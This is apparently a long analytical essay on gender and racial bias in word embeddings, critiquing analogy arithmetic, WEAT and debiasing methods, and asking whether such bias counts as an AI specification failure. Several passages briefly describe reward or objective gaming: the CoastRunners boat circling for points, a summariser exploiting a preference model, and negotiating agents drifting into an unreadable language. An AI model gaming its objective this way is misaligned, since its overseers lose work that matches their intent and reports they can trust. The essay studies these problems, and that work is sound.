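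Gabriel and Ghazavi connect the two by asking whom a system should be aligned with. They say technical research mostly considers one machine and one person, and tries to make the machine follow that person's instructions, intentions or preferences. Any of these can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. If a recruiter prefers men, for example, women would still get fewer interviews even if the recruiter's AI assistant were perfectly obedient. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore want AI systems to embody principles that the people they affect would widely endorse, and they credit fairness researchers with already working on this. Whom to align with is also the subject of the chapter that Christian had no room for.

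They also draw a lesson for value learning. If a machine is to infer values from human behaviour, someone has to choose the data, justify the choice and make sure that the machine doesn't pick up unjustifiable bias. Their example is the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected millions of people's views on whom a self-driving car should save in an emergency. Participants in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. Embedding bias would also illustrate the lesson well, but the Moral Machine has the advantage that its participants were asked for moral judgements, while the journalists who wrote word2vec's training text were not.

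### Stereotypes as misspecified data

Iason Gabriel also co-wrote Kenton and colleagues' paper, so the two closest allusions to embedding bias are not independent. Both date from 2021, after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had made many alignment researchers more interested in text. Kenton and colleagues explicitly disagree with the older assumption that a system that only produces language can do little harm.

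Kenton and colleagues class bias in web text as misspecified data, meaning data from which a system learns something other than what people want, and they describe how the bias can survive an attempt to remove it. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text by training on more text than its developers can check. OpenAI tried to improve GPT-3's training text with a program that scored web pages on how closely they resembled WebText, a more carefully selected collection. But Kenton and colleagues cite evidence of bias in WebText too, from a 2019 study by Tan and Celis, *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*.

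Kenton and colleagues cite a study of bias in contextualised word representations, the successors of word embeddings. Word2vec gives "nurse" the same vector wherever it appears, while a newer language model calculates a different vector for each sentence that contains the word. "Alludes" seems the better description of how they use the example, because they cite the study only as evidence about a collection of text and don't discuss its vectors, draw an analogy or give a measurement of bias. One could also reasonably say that they name the example, since the study is about bias in vectors that represent words.

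Kenton and colleagues return to stereotypes when they discuss harmful content. Some harmful output is openly offensive, but the harm can also be statistical, as when a program's output implies more often that a doctor is male than that a doctor is female. Each sentence about a male doctor may be fine on its own, so someone has to count many sentences to find the problem. This example is closer to "doctor − man + woman" than anything in the other four research publications, though the program is writing sentences and not completing an analogy. One of the studies they cite here, by Jentzsch and colleagues, has nearly the same title as the WEAT paper, with "moral choices" in place of "biases". Kenton and colleagues worry that language models could entrench existing norms and make the bad ones harder to challenge.

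The boat example appears separately, under objective gaming. Most known cases of gaming involve agents that act in a physical or simulated world, but Kenton and colleagues found two in language. One program learned to write summaries that scored well on a model of human preferences but that people rated poorly. Another learned to negotiate by practising against earlier versions of itself and developed a language people couldn't understand, because its reward depended only on successful deals.

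The two examples are less separate than the headings suggest. Kenton and colleagues treat a faulty reward as one kind of misspecified data, so they trace both the boat's circling and a language model's stereotypes to the same general cause, a designer's mistake about what the system should learn from. That diagnosis may be wrong for stereotypes, but it connects the two examples more closely than Gabriel and Ghazavi's chapter does.

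The paper covers harm that follows directly from a designer's fault, and only briefly lists other issues that fairness researchers care about. These include worse performance for speakers of some dialects, and a tension between removing stereotypes from a program's language and having it talk the way its users do. Kenton and colleagues add that attempts to make a program's language more ethical involve value judgements, which could be mistaken or illegitimate. The same objection applies to debiasing an embedding.

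### An example that gets worse with scale

Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote after GPT-3 and discuss language models at length, but they illustrate proxy gaming with the boat and a story about Delhi, where a governor supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The shift towards language therefore does not by itself explain who used the example.

Their agenda lists fairness among the values that machines should learn, along with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve. Later they list fairness, privacy and ethics as neighbouring fields, which they strongly support but leave out for reasons of scope.

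They cite two sources that could have supplied an example of bias, but use both for other purposes. They cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, only to support the point that safety will also need work on policy and governance. They cite Microsoft's statement about Tay, a chatbot that the company withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages, when discussing how to defend systems against people who feed them bad data.

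The most likely reason for the omission is how they chose their problems. They concentrate on cases where greater capability should make systems less safe, or where the problem is likely to become harder within the decade for some other reason. The boat example fits those criteria much better than word-embedding bias does.

Hendrycks and colleagues do mention that language models learn from human writing to repeat common misconceptions. This illustrates much the same point as the "nurse" analogy, that a program can reproduce more of people's errors because it has become better at predicting what they write. Since the tendency increased with size in the models of the time, it was the better example for researchers mainly concerned with what would happen as models grew.

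## Does "doctor − man + woman = nurse" show what readers were told it shows?

The usual software for analogy arithmetic excludes the words in the question from its results, so it cannot return "doctor" for "doctor − man + woman". The answer "nurse" therefore doesn't show that "nurse" was a better match than "doctor", although the sum gives that impression. There is good evidence that word embeddings associate nursing with women, but this sum is a weak part of that evidence.

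### Why the answer could not be "doctor"

A toy example with two coordinates shows the problem. Let the first coordinate run from female (negative) to male (positive), and let the second stand for medicine. Put doctor at (0.1, 1), leaning slightly male, and nurse at (−0.4, 1), leaning clearly female. If woman − man is (−0.2, 0), then

$$\vec{doctor}-\vec{man}+\vec{woman}=(0.1,\,1)+(-0.2,\,0)=(-0.1,\,1)$$

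The program now looks for the word with the highest cosine similarity to this target, t:

$$\cos(\vec{t},\vec{doctor})=\frac{-0.01+1}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{1.01}}\approx 0.98\qquad \cos(\vec{t},\vec{nurse})=\frac{0.04+1}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{1.16}}\approx 0.96$$

"Doctor" is closer. "Nurse" wins only because the rule excludes "doctor".

Excluding the question's own words can also produce the opposite analogy. For nurse − man + woman, the target is (−0.6, 1), and the nearest word is "nurse" itself. With "nurse" excluded, the only word left is "doctor", so the program that returns "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" also returns "man is to nurse as woman is to doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues describe this behaviour in an appendix to the homemaker paper. They write that when the nearest word is the one in the question, the search often settles on a very similar word, and in most of these cases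 it produces both opposing analogies. They disclosed the rule, but few of the people who repeated the analogy mentioned it.

### Letting the program answer "doctor"

In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) changed the software so that it could return words from the question, and reran three well-known analogies on the Google News embedding. They also tried the formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate word pairs, with and without its original limits.

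| Question | Standard search | Input words allowed | Pair formula | Pair formula, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

With the ban lifted, the standard search returned the original occupation all three times. A variant that multiplies similarities instead of adding them gave the same answers throughout.

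In the first row, even the ordinary search surprisingly returns "gynecologist", a kind of doctor, instead of "nurse" for man and woman. In a 2019 draft of the article, Nissim and colleagues noted that the top ten answers also included "obstetrician" and "midwife", and suggested that the results may reflect who the patients are rather than who does the job. An unrestricted search for the word that relates to "dog" as "doctor" relates to "man" returns "veterinarian", which people take to mean that vets treat dogs, not that they are dogs.

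The ban prevents the program from giving the unbiased answer, "doctor", but lifting it makes the program return "doctor" too easily for that answer to show a lack of bias. Without the ban, the program also tends to answer that man is to king as woman is to king, and its average accuracy across the categories of Google's analogy test falls from 71 per cent to 21 per cent. In the toy example, "nurse" leans female by construction, yet the unrestricted search still returns "doctor". It would return "nurse" only if the step from man to woman were longer than about 0.24, instead of 0.2.

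The restricted search does provide a little information about gender. It excludes "doctor", but it could have returned "physician", which was also in the vocabulary, instead of "nurse". When Bolukbasi and colleagues completed "he is to doctor as she is to X", they got "nurse" from the original embedding and "physician" after removing the gender component from gender-neutral words. So gender did affect the answer, but this is a much weaker result than the one readers usually take away.

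### The list of pairs is better evidence

The criticism does less damage to the other method in the homemaker paper, in which the program received only "she" and "he" and searched for pairs of words that differ in the same direction. A pair made of the same word twice has no difference to measure, so it scores zero, and "doctor–doctor" could never have made the list. But nobody was asking for the female counterpart of a doctor. The program was listing words that differ by gender, and crowd workers then judged which pairs were stereotypes. Nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry remain on that list whatever the standard search does with its input words. (The homemaker analogy in the title came from the standard search, so the paper's best-known result rests on its weaker method.)

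Researchers using the pair formula must choose two settings. One limits how far apart the two words may be, and the other limits the vocabulary, which Bolukbasi and colleagues drew from the 50,000 most frequent words. Nissim and colleagues varied both for the man–woman version of the doctor question. With 10,000 words the answer was "doctors", "nurse" or "woman", depending on the distance allowed. At the original settings it was "midwife", and with 100,000 words it was "gynecologist" at every distance they tried. Researchers have no set of correct answers for tuning these settings. The individual pairs are therefore less reliable than they look in print, though "nurse" was still the answer for he and she without the limits, as the second row of the table shows.

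The researcher's choice of question matters too. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and others on racial and religious bias in embeddings. In the first version, Manzini's team had accidentally reversed their question. They reported that black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police, when the program had returned "police" for black people and "criminal" for Caucasians. They corrected this in later versions, but some of the reported words were far from the top of the program's list. One, "warzone", had an average position of 7,172 when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it. Anyone who reads far enough down a list of thousands of words will find an offensive one. Examples from the second version nevertheless appeared in the president's opening speech at the 2019 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

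Analogies also gave a misleading picture of how well debiasing worked. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated a new list of pairs after debiasing and found that the share of stereotypes had fallen from 19 to 6 per cent. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, instead checked what happened to existing analogies. Among those with a strong gender component, debiasing had preserved 80 per cent of the stereotyped ones but only 16.5 per cent of the appropriate ones, such as king and queen. They attributed this to the list of words that debiasing was supposed to leave unchanged, which included "wolf cub" but not "godfather". When they chose those words by a better method, the same mathematical operation preserved 36.7 per cent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 per cent of the appropriate ones.

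### Is WEAT any safer?

WEAT does not search for a missing word, so the ban on input words doesn't affect it. It has other weaknesses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved two of them.

The first objection concerns word frequency. Common words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose "door" has the same statistical connection with a male word and a female word in the training text. If one of those two words is more common, its longer vector lowers its cosine similarity to "door", and WEAT registers a bias that the text does not contain. This often matters little for gender, because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Pleasant and unpleasant words may not be, so the race results are more open to this objection than the gender results.

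*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) tests how far frequency alone can distort such measurements. All the words of Wikipedia were shuffled into random order five times, so that no word had meaningful neighbours. In embeddings trained on the shuffled text, more frequent words still came out as more male on average, with both skip-gram and GloVe. A measure that works directly from counts of words appearing together showed no clear dependence on frequency.

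The second weakness is in the effect size. If each set of target words contains a single word, with scores s₁ and s₂, the spread in the denominator is half the gap between them:

$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm 2$$

The effect size is always the maximum, however small the gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues got an effect size of 2 for "dog" and "cat" from a difference of 0.001. They could also reverse results by choosing different attribute words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they used "man" and "woman".

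Caliskan and colleagues tested lists of words rather than single words, and took the lists largely from earlier psychological studies, which left less room to contrive a result. The door example is a good reason to distrust a WEAT score from someone who picked the words to suit the conclusion, and not to treat an effect size of 1.8 as a measure of how large a bias is. Ethayarajh and colleagues go further and conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but a difference in word frequency could hide a real association as easily as create a false one.

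In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Alicja Dobrzeniecka and Rafal Urbaniak object that WEAT averages many cosine similarities before it compares the groups, which hides how much the individual values vary. They simulated two groups of eight words with no bias by drawing every similarity at random from the same distribution. One sample had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value, though a plot of its individual values showed no obvious bias. They ran the simulation 10,000 times and reported that scores at least this extreme were not unusual. If so, a single score of that size is weak evidence of bias, and several of Caliskan and colleagues' scores are no larger. But chance is unlikely to explain why all ten GloVe results went the same way as the human ones. If each result were equally likely to go either way and the tests were independent, all ten would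 match about once in a thousand attempts. The tests share some words, so they are not fully independent.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak analysed individual similarities in real embeddings and usually found wide uncertainty and small differences. For flowers and insects, the expected attributes were only slightly closer than neutral words. Hardly anyone doubts that people write more pleasantly about flowers than about insects, so an analysis that barely detects this could easily miss a real social stereotype. The study is therefore not persuasive evidence that the stereotypes are absent.

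The newest work suggests that the errors go in both directions. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) examine how vectors bunch together in one part of the space, which makes even unrelated words look similar. The average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors was 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model, and 0.192 in a GloVe embedding. They rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction, then ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models. Over 30 per cent of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell.

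This is another reason to rely on the pattern across several tests instead of any one score. It doesn't mean that a third of Caliskan and colleagues' findings were wrong, because the 70 results include results from newer language models, some with far more distorted spaces than GloVe, and Ono and colleagues tested a smaller GloVe embedding than Caliskan and colleagues used.

### The evidence that survives

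The best evidence for gender bias in embeddings comes from comparing the positions of occupation words with outside data, which requires neither analogy arithmetic nor WEAT's effect size. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared these positions with crowd workers' ratings, and Caliskan and colleagues compared them with employment statistics. Both found agreement, and the match with employment statistics was especially close. Word frequency may have affected some of the positions, but it is unlikely to explain why they match the American labour market. Nissim and colleagues criticise the use of analogies but state that embeddings do encode human biases.

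These methods also score each word separately, which an analogy cannot do. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) makes this point about analogies in general: they identify pairs of words with a supposedly gendered relationship and don't measure the bias of either one. "Doctor − man + woman = nurse" sounds as if "doctor" were male and "nurse" female. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured both in a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia, using a score that avoids dividing by the length of the word's vector. Negative numbers are female:

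| Word | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| Doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| Queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| King | 0.058 | 0.200 |

"Doctor" is nearly neutral here and, if anything, leans slightly towards women. Almost all of the skew is in "nurse", which leans further towards women than "queen" does. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman" in the Google News embedding, so the result for "doctor" may depend on the training text.

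The table also shows that training can strengthen an association. Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average strength of the gender association rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it hardly changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to the way an embedding places words used in similar contexts close together. The exact figures for the text depend on some estimated constants, but the contrast between the two groups of words is large.

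None of this shows how much harm an embedding does once someone builds it into a product. Researchers later used WEAT to predict bias in other software, though it wasn't designed for that. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports that measures of this kind don't track bias in applications, so a poor score doesn't prove that a hiring tool discriminates. A good score doesn't guarantee that the tool is fair either. WEAT can confirm a stereotype, but *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that the test cannot prove there isn't one.

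### How the story changed in the retelling

The homemaker paper gives the doctor–nurse analogy with "father" and "mother" and with "he" and "she". Christian uses "man" and "woman", as do Ethayarajh and colleagues, who cite the paper for that version. Nissim and colleagues got "gynecologist" when they tested it. Bolukbasi and Kalai may still have seen "nurse" in 2015 if they were using a smaller vocabulary, because "gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, just outside the 50,000 from which their paper drew.

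Reviewers of Christian's book introduced plainer errors. Kirkus, for example, printed the sum as "man – doctor + woman". In the toy example, with man at (0.1, 0) and woman at (−0.1, 0), that comes to (−0.1, −1), which points directly away from "doctor" and almost directly away from "nurse". The slip is small, but it suggests that readers can accept the sum as a kind of slogan, without following the arithmetic.

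In a 2024 review in a Hofstra University labour journal, Alexander Chestnut writes that word2vec's creators typed in the question and got "nurse", but Bolukbasi and Kalai did that. The mistake makes the story more like the racing boat story, in which developers watch their own system do something they never intended. Chestnut also concludes that the sexist answers must result from bias in the training data. The text did supply the association, but training made "nurse" more than five times as female as it was in Wikipedia, and a programmer's rule kept "doctor" from being the answer.

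## Is embedding bias a specification failure?

Embedding bias is a specification failure if what developers gave the program didn't match what they wanted. Google's researchers gave word2vec text and a formula for scoring its guesses, and the program did roughly what the formula rewards. The mismatch is clearer later, when a developer who wants to rank job applicants by ability builds the ranking on vectors that also reflect who usually does which job.

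### What the formula rewards

In skip-gram, the version of word2vec that guesses a word's neighbours, the program adjusts its vectors to make this average as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\bigl[\log p(x_{i-m}\mid x_i)+\log p(x_{i+m}\mid x_i)\bigr]$$

N is the number of words in the training text, $x_i$ is the word at position i, m is the distance to a neighbour, and L is the number of neighbours that count on each side. p is the probability the program gives to the neighbour that actually appears in that place. The logarithm of p is negative and gets closer to zero as the guess improves.

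To calculate p exactly, the program would have to compare each neighbour with the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Mikolov and colleagues therefore replaced the calculation with an easier task, called negative sampling. The program takes real pairs of neighbouring words from the text, makes fake pairs by drawing the second word at random, and learns to tell them apart. For each real pair, it tries to maximise

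$$\log\sigma(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{n_i\sim P}\left[\log\sigma(-\vec{w}\cdot\vec{n}_i)\right]$$

Here $\vec{w}$ is the vector of the central word and $\vec{c}$ is the vector of its real neighbour. The k random words $n_i$ come from a distribution P in which common words are more likely, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these draws. Mikolov and colleagues suggest 5 to 20 random words per real pair for a small body of text and 2 to 5 for a large one.

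The dot product $\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1, which works as the program's estimate of the chance that the pair is real. The first term of the formula rewards high estimates for real pairs, and the second rewards low estimates for random ones.

No part of the formula concerns gender, fairness or truth. The score depends only on how well the vectors predict which words appear together, so accurate, prejudiced and fictional sentences all count in the same way.

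### Eighty times near "she"

Suppose that "nurse" appears near "she" 80 times and near "he" 20 times, and that the two pronouns are equally common. Suppose also that the program draws one random word for each real neighbour (k = 1), and that this produces 10 fake pairs of "nurse" with each pronoun. Of the 90 nurse–she pairs, 80 are real, so the best estimate is 8/9, or odds of 8 to 1. Of the 30 nurse–he pairs, 20 are real, which gives odds of 2 to 1. The dot product that produces the best estimate is the logarithm of these odds, so the two associations differ by

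$$\log_2\frac{80}{10}-\log_2\frac{20}{10}=\log_2 4=2\text{ bits}$$

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved the general result. The score is highest when every pair of words satisfies

$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

where #(w, c) is the number of times the pair appears, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each word, and |D| is the number of pairs in the text. The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which measures how much more often they appear together than chance would produce. Since log k shifts every pair by the same amount, the gap of 2 bits is the same whatever k is.

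A neutral embedding would get a worse score because it would predict the text less well. If "nurse" had to have the same dot product with both pronouns, the best shared estimate would be 100/120, and the total score for these pairs would fall from −50.5 to −54.1 (in natural logarithms). In this sense, the model that learned the stereotype did what its designers asked.

Real embeddings follow the formula only approximately. Levy and Goldberg's result is exact if the vectors have enough coordinates to fit every pair independently. With fewer coordinates, the program cannot fit every pair exactly, and it fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on Wikipedia with k = 1, the score was 29 per cent away from the optimum with 500 coordinates and 7 per cent away with 1,000. The formula also relates one word's vector as a centre to another word's separate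 vector as a neighbour, whereas researchers who measure bias usually compare two centre vectors.

The compromise can exaggerate a stereotype, as it probably did for "nurse" in the Wikipedia embedding that Ethayarajh and colleagues measured. It also places "Toronto" near "Melbourne", even if the two seldom appear in the same sentence. Users value that placement, so it is hard to call the compromise a malfunction when it affects "nurse".

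### Was the data wrong?

If the formula mostly reproduces the text, perhaps the designers should have supplied different text. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) traced bias to particular documents. They trained embeddings on 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and used WEAT to measure how much more closely science words were associated with men than arts words were.

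Deleting an article, training a new embedding and measuring the difference would show the article's contribution directly, but doing this 1.4 million times is impractical. Brunet and colleagues instead adapted influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if some of its data were missing. They checked the estimates by deleting sets of articles and retraining. The predicted and measured changes agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 (1 would be a perfect linear fit).

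Deleting the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1 per cent of the total, reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. In GloVe, deleting just 1,000 articles reversed the association, while deleting 10,000 at random made no significant difference. The embeddings still solved analogies about as well as before.

This is weaker support for blaming the data than it first appears, because the small amount of text that seems to cause nearly all the bias was not bad in any ordinary sense. Many of the articles that increased the bias were about male scientists and engineers. They included several obituaries and an article listing 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced the bias. Removing the obituaries of male astronomers from a newspaper archive would lower the WEAT score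 but make the archive worse.

The small number of articles is also partly due to the test. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their respective WEAT lists. A few articles can move the vector of a rare word a long way, and because each list has only eight words, the average moves too. A second measure of gender bias shifted similarly, but it used the same lists. The experiment therefore shows how easily someone can change the score by choosing which articles to delete, but it is much weaker evidence that deleting them would remove stereotypes from the rest of the vocabulary.

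Still, designers choose the training text, and a different choice gives a different embedding. This is enough for embedding bias to fit Kenton and colleagues' category of misspecified data, which does not require any particular article to be false or offensive.

### Was the objective wrong?

Predicting neighbouring words is a stand-in for what users want, vectors useful for tasks such as search and translation. One could therefore say that Google's team optimised the wrong thing, much as OpenAI did when it rewarded the boat for points.

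The stereotype appears even without a training objective, which is a problem for this diagnosis. Brunet and colleagues also represented each word by a table of its associations with other words, calculated from counts without any training. Across 2,000 randomly generated sets of words, WEAT scores from the table agreed fairly well with scores from GloVe (r² = 0.725). The training objective can strengthen an association, as it did for "nurse", but it didn't create it. Almost any method that learns word meanings from usage will pick it up.

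Designers could add a penalty for gender associations, but they would first have to decide which words should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues made this decision for their debiasing method by searching dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "brother", picking out 218 gender-specific words by hand, and using a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries. Some cases have no good answer. "Nursing" is a profession open to anyone, but it also means breastfeeding. "Rabbi" is gender-neutral in some Jewish congregations and not in others.

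Bolukbasi and colleagues call the choice partly subjective and think it should ideally depend on the application. If they are right, Google's researchers could not have written the missing term in 2013, because they didn't know how other people would use the vectors.

### Was it a sound description put to the wrong use?

A third possibility is that the embedding adequately describes how people write, and the fault lies with whoever uses it to make decisions. The close match that Caliskan and colleagues found between embeddings and American employment figures supports this view, as do two other studies.

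*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compares embeddings for different decades with the American workforce of the time. As women's share of occupations changed, the embeddings changed with it. A given score also corresponded to nearly the same share of women in every decade. For example, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation in which about 12 per cent of workers were women. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compares embeddings with the workforce in 62 occupations in the United Kingdom and reports a correlation of 0.57, well below Caliskan and colleagues' 0.90. Embeddings can therefore be quite a rough description of the workforce.

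An embedding describes writing directly and the world only indirectly. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* gives the example of heads, which people mention more often than kidneys even though kidneys are not rarer. The defence that embeddings are accurate is also weaker for the racial associations, because even if they accurately describe a body of text, they are describing its prejudice.

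The misuse itself can be called deployment bias, which *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) defines as a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. The paper's example is a tool for predicting whether someone will commit another crime, which courts may also use to help decide sentence length. An embedding in a hiring system looks similar, because it can predict words well and still be a poor basis for comparing applicants.

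The comparison is not perfect, because the risk tool had a definite purpose and word2vec did not. Google released general-purpose vectors, so it is hard to say that a search engine misuses them. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that developers should use debiased vectors by default. They accepted that the original associations might be useful statistics in special cases, but thought the risk of amplifying discrimination was a good reason to "err on the side of neutrality". Some might object that we should debias society instead of word embeddings. They replied that software that at least doesn't amplify bias might also help reduce it in society slightly.

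Wrong use seems the best of the three diagnoses, and it places the specification failure in the system built with the embeddings. It isn't clear that word2vec's designers had any intention about stereotypes that the program could violate. But if the builder of a hiring system wants to rank applicants by ability and supplies vectors in which "programmer" is closer to "John" than to "Mary", those vectors clearly don't match the builder's intention.

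### Why it isn't reward gaming

The boat in CoastRunners earned points by circling a lagoon, and its actions affected how many points it could collect next. Word2vec takes no actions. Its vectors cannot change which sentence comes next in the training text, and its formula has no loophole to exploit.

The two cases also differ in how much the unwanted result contributes to the score. The boat earned its points by circling, so it would have lost most of them if it had stopped. An embedding gains very little from its stereotypes. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from neutral words, the embedding's score went from 62.3 to 62.4 on one standard test of word similarity, went from 54.5 to 54.1 on another, and stayed at 57.0 on an analogy test. The neutral vectors do slightly worse by the training formula, but these tests are closer to what users care about.

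The two cases also differ in how much they depend on the learning algorithm's skill. A weaker algorithm might never have discovered the lagoon, but even a table of word counts contains the stereotype.

In both cases, though, the learning algorithm worked properly and people disliked the result. Neither fault shows up in the score, so OpenAI's researchers had to watch the boat, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had to look at the word pairs. This similarity is enough to class both as specification failures in the broad sense, but we can infer little from it about whether the same remedy would help.

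### Subtracting gender

If the specification is at fault, a better one ought to repair the result. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method is the best-known attempt. They took ten pairs of words, such as she–he and daughter–son, and found the single direction g that best accounts for the differences within the pairs. They then subtracted from every supposedly neutral word the part of its vector that lies along g, and rescaled what was left to length 1:

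$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}}=\frac{\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}}{\|\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}\|}$$

After this projection step, the dot product of the new vector with g is zero, so "nurse" has no gender component. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. Without it, "babysit" would stay closer to "grandmother". But the adjustment also removes a useful distinction, because "to grandfather" can mean to exempt something from a new rule and "to grandmother" can't.

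The method reduced the share of stereotyped analogies from 19 to 6 per cent and also seemed to weaken less direct associations. Before debiasing, the five occupations nearest the softball end of a line from "softball" to "football" included receptionist, waitress and registered nurse. Afterwards, those three had dropped out of the top five, infielder and major leaguer had entered it, and bookkeeper remained.

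Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, projection gives the same vectors as training on text in which each neutral word is equally associated with both members of every pair. In the example above, this would be like rewriting the text so that "nurse" appeared near each pronoun 50 times. The guarantee covers only the pairs that define the subtraction, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more closely associated with "policeman" or with "policewoman". Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure doesn't quite meet the proof's conditions, because they set all vectors to length 1 beforehand, which discards information the proof needs, and subtracted only one direction, where the proof requires subtracting every direction that the pairs define.

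### What was left

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether they could still recover gender from embeddings after debiasing. They examined the projected embedding, which had been repaired after training, and one that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues made in 2018 by changing GloVe's training objective itself. The new objective pushed gender information into one coordinate of each vector, and users could then discard that coordinate.

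In one experiment, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards men. They had a program sort the words into two groups by similarity, without telling it anything about gender. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

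| Experiment | Method of debiasing | Accuracy without debiasing | Accuracy with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words | Projection | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Sorting 1,000 words | Altered formula | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting 4,000 words | Projection | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Predicting 4,000 words | Altered formula | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The reason is that most words are about as similar to each other as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

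In a small example of how this happens, each word has three coordinates. The first stands for gender, the second for other habits of usage that typically female jobs share in print, and the third for everything else. Nurse is at (−0.5, 0.7, 0.5), receptionist at (−0.5, 0.7, −0.5) and captain at (0.5, −0.7, 0.5). Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the cosine similarity of nurse and receptionist from 0.49 to 0.32, and raises that of nurse and captain from −0.49 to −0.32. Nurse is still much closer to receptionist than to captain, and the second coordinate still separates both from captain.

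Gonen and Goldberg regard pairs like he–doctor and she–nurse as "party tricks". They are more worried about a program that learns which résumés to favour from an employer's past decisions. Even if it never saw an applicant's gender, it could learn to prefer words associated with other typically male words. They did not build such a program, so their evidence bears on whether discrimination could happen, not how much would. They also chose the most strongly gendered words, whose gender should be easiest to recover.

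A further difficulty is that some of the gender information Gonen and Goldberg recovered is part of what the words mean. "Nurse" ought to be close to "caregiver". Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male and are similar for good reasons. An embedding from which nobody could recover gender would probably have lost a good deal of information about what nurses do. Gonen and Goldberg are right that the existing methods don't make an embedding gender-neutral, but probably no method could do so and leave it equally useful.

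The attempt to remove the bias illustrates a specification problem better than the bias itself does. Researchers wanted to remove a gender stereotype and measured it by how far a word's vector leaned along one direction, called the gender direction. When they reduced that measure to zero, much of the stereotype remained. As Gonen and Goldberg put it, the gender direction provides a way to measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

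### Alignment training and the word "black"

Developers of language models correct unwanted behaviour with a further stage of training, often called alignment, which is meant to make the model's answers helpful and harmless. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested how this training affects racial stereotypes. They compared two versions of Llama 3 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024. Both had the same initial training on text, but only one had been aligned.

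The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". The implicit version gave the model the two objects and told it to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts replaced the weapons with words for guilt or with unpleasant adjectives. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the explicit statements and, in the implicit task, pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

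| Prompt | Before alignment | After alignment | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.13% | about 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

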